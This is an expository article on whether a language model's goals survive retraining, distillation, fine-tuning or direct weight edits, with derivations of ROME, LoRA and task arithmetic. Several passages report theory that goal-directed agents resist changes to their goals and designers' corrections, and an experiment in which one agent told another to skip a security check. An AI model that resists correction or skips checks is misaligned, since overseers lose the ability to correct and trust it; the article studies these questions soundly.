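# Retraining versus editing neural network weights, and how well each keeps existing goals

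## The four methods and the question of whether goals survive them

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on its weights, a large collection of numbers, and only slightly on instructions that a programmer wrote. Input such as the words of a question passes through layers of simple units, and each weight sets how strongly one unit affects another. Language models, the networks that produce text, have billions of weights. An algorithm sets them during training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes, over billions or trillions of examples, to improve the network's performance.

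The usual way to improve a neural network is to get better weights, and there are four main ways to do that: train a new network from scratch, train a new network to imitate the old one, train the old one further, or compute a change to chosen weights and write it in. The old network may have had goals, and these may not survive the change. A goal here means a lasting disposition to bring about certain outcomes, inferred from behaviour across many situations, and does not imply consciousness. Goal preservation is the degree to which the changed network has the same goals as the original. Drift is an unintended change in values or behaviour caused by a change to the weights. It is unclear whether the four methods differ in how well they preserve goals, or even whether they are distinct methods rather than settings of one process.

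### One model, four ways to improve it

Suppose a developer has a language model that is known to prefer explaining a concept to recommending a product. Real models behave this way. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose and answer one question from each of a series of pairs. Concept explanation ranked near the top for nearly every model, and requests for recommendations scored strongly negative in all 20. This preference is minor compared with a goal like winning a war, but it can be measured before and after a change to the model. The developer now wants to make the model better at mathematics without changing this preference.

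Retraining from a random start is the most expensive method. The developer discards the old weights, draws new ones at random, and trains them with more mathematics in the data. For a leading model, the first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The initial weights and the order of the data are random choices fixed by a number called the seed, so two runs that differ only in their seed end with different weights. The new network keeps nothing from the old one unless the developer puts it back through the data or the training signal.

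Distillation trains a new network, the student, on the outputs of an old one, the teacher, until the student's outputs come close to the teacher's. In self-distillation, the teacher is an earlier version of the same network, or the same network with a different prompt, perhaps one that includes worked solutions. The student may already be trained when distillation begins. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger model. Distillation of this kind is hard to distinguish from the next method.

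That method keeps the existing weights and continues training them. Starting from an already trained network is called a warm start, and fine-tuning is training of this kind, usually on much less data than the original training used. For mathematics, a developer would probably use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the kind of output that earned a reward more likely. This is on-policy training, meaning that the network learns from text it has just produced, unlike in fine-tuning on a textbook's solutions.

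In a weight edit, someone uses a formula to calculate which weights to change and by how much, then writes in the new values without a training run. One common form, the rank-one update, adds the product of a column vector and a row vector to a weight matrix. In a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, such an update can change all 16 million entries, though 8,000 numbers specify it completely. It is less clear what formula would make a model better at mathematics.

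Each of these methods produces a separate set of weights, so the developer can keep the old model and compare it with the new one. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, lists pre-trained weights, intermediate checkpoints and the weights of fine-tuned models as separate types.

### Why a successor should share the goals

The developer has an ordinary reason to want the preference kept, which is that it knows the old model better than the new one. An agent that chooses its own improvements would also have a reason, because it would judge any change to its goals by the goals it already has. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, illustrated this with an agent that loves books and faces a change, through some mutation or malicious suggestion, that would make it want to burn them. The agent can foresee that it would burn books after the change, finds this terrible by its current goal,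 and refuses. Self-modification is both very attractive and very dangerous to such an agent, because a better algorithm would serve it for the rest of its existence and a subtly altered goal would work against it for just as long.

Omohundro allowed three exceptions, none of which has much to do with a model learning mathematics. The first is an agent whose goal refers to its own goal. The second is an agent that would save significant storage by deleting parts of its goal it never expects to use. The third is an agent that adopts a taste for retribution and shows it to others to deter them.

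Whether the agent can keep its goals, as it would want to, depends on where they are stored. Omohundro worked with a utility function, a rule that assigns every outcome a number for how desirable it is. If a programmer has written that rule as a separate piece of code, preserving it is nearly trivial. The agent can copy those lines and rewrite the search procedure, the memory and everything else, and the new program will pursue the same goals as the old one. Omohundro granted that early systems might have goals only implicitly, "buried, encoded in an algorithm", and expected them to make their goals explicit before they changed themselves.

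A trained network has no lines of code that state its goal. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, distinguishes the objective function, which is the code that assigns reward during training, from whatever the network learned to pursue under that reward. Anyone can copy the objective function, but Salib describes what the network learned as "spread chaotically across billions of parameters". The two can differ. In one experiment that Salib recounts, researchers rewarded a system for opening chests, each of which used up a key, in an environment that always had more chests than keys. When they moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys, even though half were useless. A successor trained with a copy of the same reward code would also be rewarded for opening chests, but it might learn to value keys, chests, or something else that coincided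 with reward.

Copying every weight in a network also copies its goals, as Salib agrees. If a goal refers to the agent itself, however, such as maximising the metal that *I* bend, the copy becomes a competitor. It is hard to copy the goals while changing the rest of the network. The developer in the example would like to keep the weights behind the preference for explaining fixed and improve the others, but has no general way of telling which weights those are.

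### When self-modification is harmless

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned Omohundro's argument into a theorem. At every step in their model, the agent chooses an action in the world and the policy it will follow from the next step on. A policy is a rule that takes everything seen so far and returns the next choice. In a variant of the model, the agent chooses its next utility function. Utility lies between 0 and 1 at each step, and a discount factor γ, below 1, makes later utility count for less. How the agent modifies itself depends on how it values the future, and Everitt and colleagues compare three designs.

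A hedonistic agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. Its best move is to install a function that always returns 1, which earns the maximum total of 1/(1 − γ) whatever happens in the world. Their example is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface, types a command that sets its own utility to 1, and has no further interest in chess. An ignorant agent scores the future by its present utility function but predicts it as though its present policy would remain in charge. Modifications make no difference to its predictions, so it is indifferent to them and may ruin itself by accident. A realistic agent also scores by its present function, but it predicts with the policy that will really be choosing:

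Q₁(h, a) = E[ u₁ + γ V₁(π′) ], where a = (world action, π′)

Here h is the history so far, u₁ is the original utility function, π′ is the policy that the action installs, and V₁(π′) is the value of the future under π′ as u₁ measures it. The theorem is that if the initial policy π₁ is optimal by this standard, then every policy πₜ that the agent later turns itself into, along the course of events it actually follows, satisfies

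Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h)).

The later selves choose exactly as well, by the original standard, as the first one would have. The proof goes by induction. A candidate policy that would act badly after even one possible observation has a lower expected value than keeping the current policy, because the agent gives every observation some probability, and so an optimal agent never installs it. Self-modification is harmless, Everitt and colleagues conclude, if and only if the agent anticipates its consequences and judges them by its current utility function. (Harmless by the agent's own lights, that is. If the designers got u₁ wrong, the same agent will resist their attempts to correct it.)

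Little of this carries over to a trained network. The theorem assumes a function u₁ that is separate from the rest of the agent and can evaluate any successor. A network has only its weights, so training that changes them also changes whatever the network would use to evaluate the result. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which policy each modification will produce. Nobody can tell from a proposed change to a billion weights how the resulting network will behave, and Everitt and colleagues name relaxing this assumption as an important next step. Their model also covers only changes that the agent makes to itself, while in the running example the developer makes the change.

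Then there is the assumption that the agent always chooses optimally. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, dropped it, and the guarantee went too. Their agent may choose an action that falls short of the best by up to ε. A loss that lies t steps ahead counts for only a fraction of its size today, so a large later loss can fit inside a small present tolerance. After t steps of possible self-modification the worst-case loss is

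min( ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ) ).

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, that loss reaches 10, all the value there is to lose, by step 67. A perfect optimiser whose utility function is off by the same ε loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.2, and this bound does not grow over time. These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not predict that real agents would do so badly. They also find that errors from slightly wrong beliefs about the environment do not compound, but their agents still know exactly what each modification does to them, which makes the result less reassuring for neural networks.

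### Three answers

With no theorem to lean on, whether goals survive a change of weights becomes an empirical matter, and there are three answers worth testing.

One possible answer, the no-difference answer, is that the choice of method makes no difference to whether goals survive. Salib comes close to this in arguing that AIs would have reason to avoid improving themselves, because the result may have goals that conflict with the original's whether an AI trains a new model from scratch or updates its own parameters through further training. The no-difference answer would gain support if all four methods changed the preference about equally for the same improvement in mathematics.

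On the same-weights answer, a model that keeps its weights keeps its goals. If the goals are somewhere in the weights, and fine-tuning changes most weights only a little, then most of whatever makes up the goals should remain, whereas starting from random weights discards all of it. But small changes to weights can affect behaviour far from the training task. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on tasks that are not necessarily harmful had measurable side effects on alignment-related behaviour. The direction and size of the shift varied between categories of behaviour and between models, and in many categories the spread across fine-tuned versions of one source model exceeded the average shift. Training on mathematics could strengthen the preference for explaining, weaken it or leave it unchanged.

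The third answer, based on behaviour and checks, is that the method matters only through how far it moves behaviour and what someone checks before accepting the change. The standard measure of how far behaviour moves is the KL divergence. If the old network gives each possible output x the probability P(x) and the new one gives it Q(x), the divergence is the sum over all outputs of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)), which is zero only when the two agree everywhere. If the old model chose explaining over recommending 90% of the time and the new one does so 60% of the time, the divergence on that choice is about 0.23 (with natural logarithms). An average over all kinds of text could easily hide this change, so this answer needs the checks as well as the divergence.

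*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) contains a strict version of such a check. A small network in a finite, fully specified world learns to judge actions by the harm they do to others. Its weights and internal representation can change as it continues to learn, but the update rule accepts a proposed change only if every decision in a certified set remains recoverable with a required margin. No one can list a language model's decisions in this way, and the paper leaves language models to future work.

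Checks also have to keep working throughout the process they are checking. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, divide self-improvement into diagnosing a limitation, proposing a revision, evaluating it and implementing it. They warn that a system able to revise this cycle may revise the evaluation too. They describe an experiment in which a contaminated benchmark led one AI agent to give another a standing instruction to skip a security check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. Because an instruction can pass on harmful behaviour without any change to the weights, examining only the weights can miss a failure to preserve goals.

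### What to measure in place of goals

Almost no study of these methods measures goals directly. Researchers measure something easier, and there are four common stand-ins.

Accuracy on old tasks is the easiest measure to collect. It shows whether the model can still do what it could do before, but not much about what it is inclined to do. In *CapTrack* (2026), which tracks what models lose in training after the main run, many models whose default behaviour had drifted strongly still performed stably when prompted appropriately. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on data meant to induce bad behaviour with matched controls. The models trained on that data lost 1.36 percentage points of capability on average, while the controls gained 0.14. That gap is too small to draw attention, even though the first group's behaviour had shifted more than the controls'. A loss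 of knowledge can also be mistaken for a change in disposition. A model that has forgotten a fact may seem newly sycophantic because it gives in to a user who misstates that fact.

Stated values come from asking the model what it cares about. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, objects that the answer comes from the same parameters whose change is in question. Results also depend on which answers the model is allowed to give. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared how 24 models ranked 16 values in the abstract with the rankings implied by their choices in 3,000 dilemmas. For one large Llama model, the correlation was about 0.2 when the model had to pick a side every time, and about 0.7 when it could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions. When models could also abstain in the dilemmas,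 the correlation for many of them fell to around zero or below. Choices with consequences, like those in Wang and colleagues' experiments, are better evidence about the running example than what the model says about itself.

Moral judgments, the model's verdicts on described cases, seem closer to values, but they also shift easily. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short, unpleasant and irrelevant passages, such as one about a foul smell, before moral choices with a clear right answer. In one small model, the average probability of the moral option fell by more than 30%, though no weights had changed. Verdicts can also change while priorities stay the same. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) found that models ranked moral concerns in nearly the same order across language conditions (a mean rank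 correlation of 0.88) but judged more leniently in Chinese. A model that gives harsher verdicts after fine-tuning may therefore have the same values but a different threshold for judging something wrong.

Implanting a preference avoids some of this guesswork, because researchers know which trait they trained into the model and can test whether it survives. But implanted traits may be unlike the ones a model acquires in ordinary training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models with implanted traits and found internal traces so strong that they obscured those of normal chat training. Such a trait might outlast a natural one or be easier to remove, so whether it survives is weak evidence about a preference learned from broad and varied data.

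Even a good behavioural test can miss drift. Kaplan fine-tuned two small models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful, and asked them about self-interest, acceptance of human oversight and harmful requests. One of the models reasons before it answers. With up to three-quarters of its training set harmful, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained on correct advice, but readings of its internal state moved steadily. When its reasoning was switched off, with the weights unchanged, its answers shifted along with the readings. A single score across all the questions would also have missed the drift, which was concentrated in a few dimensions. Kaplan's questions look like test questions, so they could miss drift in a model that behaves differently when tested. The most test-like questions showed no less drift than the others, which is some reassurance,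 but Kaplan does not claim that this is conclusive.

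## What retraining and editing have in common

Whichever method the developer uses to teach the model mathematics, the result is a new set of numbers, and one equation covers every case:

new weights = starting weights + change

The equation "new weights = old weights + change" is nearly uninformative on its own, because any two networks of the same shape differ by some list of numbers. Even a network trained from scratch could be described as the old network plus an enormous change. That would be true but misleading, because the training never used the old weights. The equation is informative only with an account of where the starting weights and the change came from, and of what happened before anyone accepted the result.

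### Five settings

Five settings describe most of what happens in both retraining and editing. The first is the starting weights, which are either random numbers or the weights of a trained network. The second is the source of the signal that decides the direction of the change, such as example text, a reward, a teacher's outputs, or an output that someone wants one layer to produce. The third is the limit on the change, which a developer can set by taking fewer or smaller steps, letting only some weights change, capping how far each may move, or penalising the KL divergence from the old network. The fourth is the check, a test that the new weights must pass before they replace the old ones. The fifth is whether anyone stores the old weights, so that the developer can restore them after a failed check.

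| | Random start | Distillation | Further training | Weight edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | New random numbers | Random numbers or trained weights | The old network's weights | The old network's weights |
| Source of the signal | Text, answers, rewards | The teacher's outputs | Text, answers, rewards | A target output for a chosen input |
| Usual limit on the change | None that refers to the old network | Distance from the teacher's outputs | Step size, number of steps, KL penalty | Least disturbance of usual inputs |

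The table leaves out the check and the storage because they do not depend on the method. A developer can spend a month testing an edit that took seconds to compute, or release a network without testing it after months of training. If checks are the main way to preserve goals, as the answer based on behaviour and checks holds, then much of what preserves goals is available with any method.

Saving what is needed to undo a change takes little storage, and for some changes very little. Someone who makes a rank-one update can save just its column and row, then later subtract their product from the new matrix to recover the old one, apart from rounding error. Even if nobody saves the column and row, the update can leave a trace. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the rank-one form of the change to identify which layers were edited.

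### One step of training

Training and editing look least alike in how they arrive at the change, so it is worth working out both for the simplest case, a single linear layer and a single input. The layer multiplies its input, a vector k, by its weight matrix W and produces the output Wk. Suppose the output should have been v. A standard measure of the error is

L = ½‖v − Wk‖².

Raising the weight in row i and column j by a small amount raises the i-th output by that amount times kⱼ. The derivative of L with respect to that weight is therefore −(v − Wk)ᵢkⱼ. Gradient descent, the basic algorithm of neural network training, moves every weight against its derivative by a step size η, which gives

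ΔW = η(v − Wk)kᵀ.

One step of training on one input changes the weight matrix by a column vector (the shortfall in the output) times a row vector (the input), which makes it a rank-one update.

Nobody supplies v for a middle layer of a deep network, so training works backwards from the error in the final output to find how each layer's output should shift. That shift takes the place of v − Wk, and the gradient for the layer is still a column times the layer's input (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2026, *EMSEdit*). A training step adds up these products over many inputs, and a run adds up many steps, so the total change usually has a much higher rank.

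After the step, the output for k is Wk + η(kᵀk)(v − Wk), which equals the target v when η = 1/(kᵀk). But the step also changes the output for every other input x that overlaps with k, by η(kᵀx)(v − Wk). This change does not depend on how often the layer receives x.

### The change that disturbs usual inputs least

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduces ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, a method for changing single facts in a language model. For instance, it can make the model place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris. ROME treats a layer as a memory that returns a stored value v for each key k. To insert a new pair, it finds the change to the layer's weights that gives the right output for the new key while interfering least with the others.

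Which change is "least" depends on how we measure it. Let C be the average of xxᵀ over the layer's usual inputs x, which measures how large those inputs tend to be in each direction. *CoRect* (2026) states the problem in its simplest form, which is to choose the change D that minimises the expected squared disturbance E‖Dx‖² over usual inputs, subject to Dk = v − Wk.

The solution takes three lines. The expected disturbance equals the trace of DCDᵀ. Setting the derivative to zero, with a column vector λ to enforce the constraint, gives DC = λkᵀ, so D = λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ. The constraint then fixes λ as (v − Wk)/(kᵀC⁻¹k), and the edit is

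ΔW = (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

No other change that hits the target does better. Any rival has the form D + N, where Nk = 0. When one multiplies out its expected disturbance, the cross term contains Nk and vanishes. What remains is the disturbance from D plus E‖Nx‖², which cannot be negative. (The argument needs C to be invertible, as Meng and colleagues assume.)

The edit is again a column times a row. The column points the same way as in the gradient step, but the row is kᵀC⁻¹ instead of kᵀ. Multiplying by C⁻¹ shrinks the row's components in directions where usual inputs are large and stretches them where usual inputs are close to zero. If C is the identity matrix, meaning that usual inputs are equally large in every direction and uncorrelated, the two formulas agree when η = 1/(kᵀk). *CaseEdit* (2025) gives ROME's update without C, which makes it exactly this gradient step.

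Some training methods also use the correction by C⁻¹. They rescale their gradients with K-FAC, an approximation to the curvature of the error, and *Moir* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that C is one of the two matrices in K-FAC. One can therefore read ROME's formula as a single training step with a rescaled gradient.

### A worked example

In a small example, a layer has two inputs and two outputs, W is the identity matrix, k = (1, 1), v = (2, 0), and C is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, so usual inputs are typically twice as large in the first direction as in the second. Before any change, Wk = (1, 1), so the shortfall v − Wk is (1, −1). For the gradient step, kᵀk = 2, so η = 1/2. For the edit, C⁻¹k = (0.25, 1) and kᵀC⁻¹k = 1.25.

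| | Gradient step | ROME's edit |
|---|---|---|
| First row of the change | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.8) |
| Second row of the change | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−0.2, −0.8) |
| New output for k | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Sum of squared weight changes | 1 | 1.36 |
| Squared disturbance of input (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| Squared disturbance of input (0, 1) | 0.5 | 1.28 |
| Expected squared disturbance | 2.5 | 1.6 |

Both updates reach the target. The edit changes the weights more than the gradient step does, but it changes the outputs for usual inputs less, because most of its weight change is in the second direction, where usual inputs have small components.

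This reduces the average disturbance but may disturb a particular goal more. For example, this layer's inputs might point in the second direction mainly when a user's request lets the model choose between explaining a concept and recommending a product. Such requests are a small part of all text, so they contribute little to C. The edit would disturb the preference for explaining more than two and a half times as much as the gradient step would, even though it would do better on the measure it was built to minimise.

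The choice of which inputs count as usual therefore matters a good deal. Meng and colleagues estimated C from Wikipedia text, while Kwon and colleagues estimated it from text that the model itself generated. In Kwon and colleagues' tests, after 20,000 edits with a related formula, one model still solved 79.9% of a set of school mathematics problems using the estimate from its own text, compared with 10.9% using the Wikipedia estimate. These tests measured skills, but the same should be true of preferences, since an encyclopedia contains few conversations in which anyone chooses between explaining and recommending.

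By the same algebra, another input x receives the fraction kᵀC⁻¹x / kᵀC⁻¹k of the change made at k. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, measured this fraction in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for facts edited in English and then queried in other languages. It peaked at about 0.4 for German, around the twelfth layer, but stayed below 0.08 in every layer for Hindi and Urdu, although the sentences had the same meaning. An edit spreads to inputs that are close to k in the layer's geometry, which may not be the inputs a person would group together. This matters for goals because a goal affects behavior across many situations that may have little in common on the surface.

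### The training inside an edit

The formula needs a k and a v, and someone has to find them. For k, Meng and colleagues run the model on short random texts that end in the name of the subject, such as the Space Needle, and average the layer's inputs at the last token of the name. (A token is a word or piece of a word.)

They find v by gradient descent, adjusting the layer's output vector until the model gives the new answer with high probability. A KL penalty keeps the model's predictions for a prompt of the form "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the edit does not change what kind of thing the model predicts the subject to be. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) lists the default settings for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The search takes 20 steps, the estimate of C uses 100,000 samples of text, and each edit takes about four seconds.

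A weight edit of this kind therefore includes a small training run, with a training signal, a step size and a limit. The run trains a single vector, which the formula then turns into weights. Editing still differs from training because no weights change during the run, but the difference is smaller than the phrase "computed by a formula" suggests.

The formula is also the same for facts and values. *CounterMoral* (2026) applies it to moral judgments, using the last token of a phrase that describes an action where the version for facts uses the subject's name.

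Some editing methods turn a gradient into an edit. In the family of methods that Li and colleagues build on, a small auxiliary network takes the column and the row of an ordinary gradient, transforms each, and multiplies the results to get the update. Researchers train this network beforehand to produce updates that make the desired change without changing the model's answers to unrelated questions. Existing versions use one gradient per edit. Li and colleagues tried several in succession and found that two worked best overall. Further steps made the model less accurate on unrelated questions, as one would expect from fine-tuning for too long.

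### Fine-tuning that resembles editing

Traffic across the line goes the other way too. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the change:

W′ = W + BA

If B has r columns and A has r rows, the change has rank at most r. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix and r = 8, the run trains 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, the method could cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000. In the usual procedure, as *BaLoRA* (2026) describes it, A starts with small random values and B with zeros, so the network behaves exactly as before when the run begins. The old weights stay unchanged and separate from BA until the developer adds BA to them after the run, so the storage setting needs no extra work.

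With r = 1 the result has the same form as ROME's edit. For the single-input error used above, the first step of low-rank fine-tuning changes the layer by η(v − Wk)kᵀAᵀA. The gradient step, ROME's edit and this step all have the shortfall v − Wk as their column, and they multiply kᵀ by the identity, C⁻¹ and AᵀA respectively. ROME computes C from measurements of the layer's inputs, while low-rank fine-tuning draws A at random.

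A limit can also take the form of an explicit budget for damage. Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, pose editing as the problem

minimise L_edit(θ) subject to d(L_cap(θ), L_cap(θ₀)) ≤ ε.

Here θ₀ stands for the old weights and θ for the new ones, L_edit is the error on the desired change, and L_cap is the error on a reference set of examples of what the model should still be able to do. The function d measures distance, and ε is the tolerance. *CrispEdit* solves this problem by gradient descent, removing from every step the directions in which the reference error curves steeply. It also proves that AlphaEdit, a popular successor to ROME, approximately solves a stricter version of the same problem. Within a layer, the *CrispEdit* method permits every direction of change that AlphaEdit permits. An editing formula is therefore a special case of limited training. A developer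 could put examples of the preference for explaining into the reference set, though the tests in *CrispEdit* cover reasoning, instruction-following and truthfulness, not preferences of this kind.

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, went further and dropped the special formulas. Earlier comparisons had found fine-tuning a poor way to edit facts. Yang and colleagues noticed that those comparisons trained on each fact until the model had memorised it before moving to the next, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. They returned to the usual practice of cycling through all the facts repeatedly. On 1,000 facts in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the success rate of one low-rank method rose from 3.8% to 90.5%. Their final version, which also updates on small batches and trains only a selected part of the network, beat the best specialised editors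 by about 34% on average in editing success.

Only the order of the steps changed here, while the starting weights, the facts, the batch size and the rest of the five settings stayed the same. Two runs with the same settings can evidently produce very different results, so the description also has to account for the path each run takes from start to finish.

### Adding one run's change to another model

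Task arithmetic takes a change that training produced and uses it as an edit. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, fine-tune a model on a task and subtract the old weights from the new ones. They call the difference τ a task vector. Anyone can then add it to a model of the same architecture, multiplied by a number λ:

θ_new = θ + λτ

Adding the task vector to the original model with λ = 1 reproduces the fine-tuned model. Other choices of λ or starting model give networks that no training run produced. Adding the vectors for two image-recognition tasks to one model kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two separate models, each fine-tuned on one task. With all eight tasks, the best combined model kept 91.2%. Ilharco and colleagues also found 427 compatible models on a public website and tried adding their task vectors to text classifiers, which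 improved accuracy by half a percentage point on average.

A negative λ reduces a behaviour. Fine-tuning GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic internet comments raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting a multiple of the resulting weight change from the original model lowered the share to 0.8%. Perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly a model predicts it, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Training the model directly to do worse at predicting toxic comments also removed the toxic outputs, but it pushed perplexity above ten billion.

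Nothing in the arithmetic keeps one behaviour separate from another, so it is not obvious that this should work. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) studied models that handle both images and text, and identified the crucial factor as disentanglement, which means that the weight changes for different tasks act largely independently. If they do, a developer might add a vector for mathematics without changing a preference. The developer would have to measure whether the two are disentangled in each model. In terms of the five settings, the signal comes from an old training run, and the check comes early because Ilharco and colleagues choose λ by testing candidate values on held-out data.

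### "Self-edits" that are training data

Conversely, a method that uses the word "edit" can be a form of retraining. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a language model writes text called self-edits. In one experiment, the model reads a passage and writes out its implications, and ordinary low-rank fine-tuning then trains the model on them. In another, on small visual puzzles, the self-edit specifies how to vary the example puzzles and sets the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. The model never chooses the value of any weight, and Zweiger and colleagues note that showing it its own weights would be infeasible.

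An outer loop trains the model to write better self-edits. The model proposes several, the system applies each one separately and tests the updated model, and training then reinforces the proposals that helped. For passages, the test is to answer questions about them without seeing the text. A 7-billion-parameter model answered 32.7% correctly before any update and 33.5% after training on the passage alone. Adding implications that the model wrote itself raised the score to 39.7%, and two rounds of the outer loop raised it to 47.0%. Using implications written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave 46.3%.

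*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up to SEAL, notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system, but that both studies restrict it to data and settings for a fixed update procedure. SEAL is therefore a form of further training, unlike methods in which a language model writes weight changes directly. It is unusual because the model supplies its own signal. The reward depends only on accuracy on the task at hand, so a self-edit that taught the passage and also weakened the preference for explaining would receive the same reward as one that only taught the passage. Zweiger and colleagues did not train for retention, and accuracy on earlier passages gradually fell as self-edits accumulated.

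### Why equal changes can have unequal effects

If the methods share so much algebra, it is tempting to conclude that the choice between them makes no difference to goals. There is some evidence in that direction. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, compared fine-tuning of a single layer, low-rank fine-tuning, and steering, which adds a fixed vector to a layer's output while the model runs. They write all three as

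(W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb),

where h is the layer's input, b is a constant that the layer adds to its output, and m₁ and m₂ set the strength. Steering changes only b. They then varied the strength and measured how strongly two models favoured answers that expressed a given trait, including psychopathy and power-seeking. The three methods produced curves of much the same shape. The preference grew in proportion to the strength at first and then levelled off, while the models' ability to give coherent and relevant answers was greatest near zero strength and declined on either side.

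This supports the no-difference answer only in part. Xu and colleagues were installing preferences, not trying to keep them, and each curve follows one direction of change as it grows. Size predicts effect quite well along a fixed direction, but two changes of the same size in different directions may not have similar effects. The algebra also fits a very broad range of things. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) points to evidence that even examples in a prompt act like an implicit rank-one change to the weights, although the stored weights stay the same. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers networks that generate other networks' weights outright. Because the algebra fits all of these, it cannot by itself identify which ones preserve goals.

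Ilharco and colleagues tested whether the direction of a weight change matters apart from its size. They subtracted the task vector for toxic text from a model's weights and, separately, added a random vector of the same magnitude. Subtracting the task vector cut toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%, while adding the random vector left both toxic outputs and perplexity (16.4) unchanged. Toxicity is a behaviour, not a goal, but nothing suggests that goals are less sensitive to direction. Retraining and editing both change weights in a direction set by the training or editing signal. If a preference depends on weights that lie in that direction, a small change may affect it more than a large random one.

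Even large changes to the weights can have no effect on what a network computes. Han and colleagues explain that swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, gives a network that computes exactly the same function. The weights may be far from where they started, but every goal is intact. So limiting how far the weights move is not necessary to preserve goals, nor does it guarantee that they survive.

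Measuring disturbance at a layer's output, as ROME does, is better than measuring it in the weights, but it still treats every part of the output alike. Kwon and colleagues prove that giving more weight to the outputs on which a preference depends would not help. For a given k and v, the best edit is the same under any weighting, because the target already fixes the vector that the edit must add to the output at k, and the least disturbing edit adds multiples of that vector to the output for every other input. Knowing exactly which outputs the preference for explaining relies on could therefore help only in choosing v, choosing the inputs that go into C, or testing the finished network.

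## Training a new network from a random start

If the developer retrains from a random start, the preference for explaining can return only through what the old and new runs have in common. Two runs of one pipeline share the architecture (how many layers the network has, how wide they are and how they connect), the training data, and the objective, which is the error that training reduces or the reward it increases. A new seed changes the initial weights and the order of the data. In the running example, the developer also adds mathematics to the data. Most experiments change only the seed, which makes it easier to see how much chance contributes.

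How similar two such networks are depends a good deal on whether one compares their weights, their predictions on ordinary text, or their behaviour on inputs unlike the training data.

### Permutation symmetry

Comparing the weights one by one is nearly useless. Let a hidden layer compute σ(W₁x), where σ is a simple function that acts on each unit separately, and let the next layer multiply the result by W₂. Let P be a permutation matrix, which puts a list of numbers in a different order. Reordering the units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, gives

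W₂Pᵀ σ(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀP σ(W₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x).

The first step holds because σ is the same function for every unit, and the second because Pᵀ undoes P. This property is called permutation symmetry, and the swapped pair of units that Han and colleagues describe is its smallest case. A layer of 1,000 units has 1,000! possible orderings, a number with 2,568 digits, and the network computes the same function under all of them. The data don't favour any ordering, so the one that training produces is a matter of chance.

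Copying or averaging weights between two networks can fail when their hidden units are in different orders, even if both networks compute the same function. Suppose networks A and B each have two hidden units that keep positive numbers and turn negative ones into 0. A has incoming weights (1, −1) and outgoing weights (1, −1). B has the same units in the other order, with incoming weights (−1, 1) and outgoing weights (−1, 1). Both return x for every input x. Copying A's first incoming weight into the first position in B changes B's incoming weights to (1, 1), so the two units cancel and the network returns 0 for every input. Averaging A and B weight by weight also produces a network that always returns 0.

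So even someone who had found the weights behind the preference for explaining could not carry them over by position, because the same positions in the new network do other work. (Copying an edit between independently trained networks runs into the same obstacle.)

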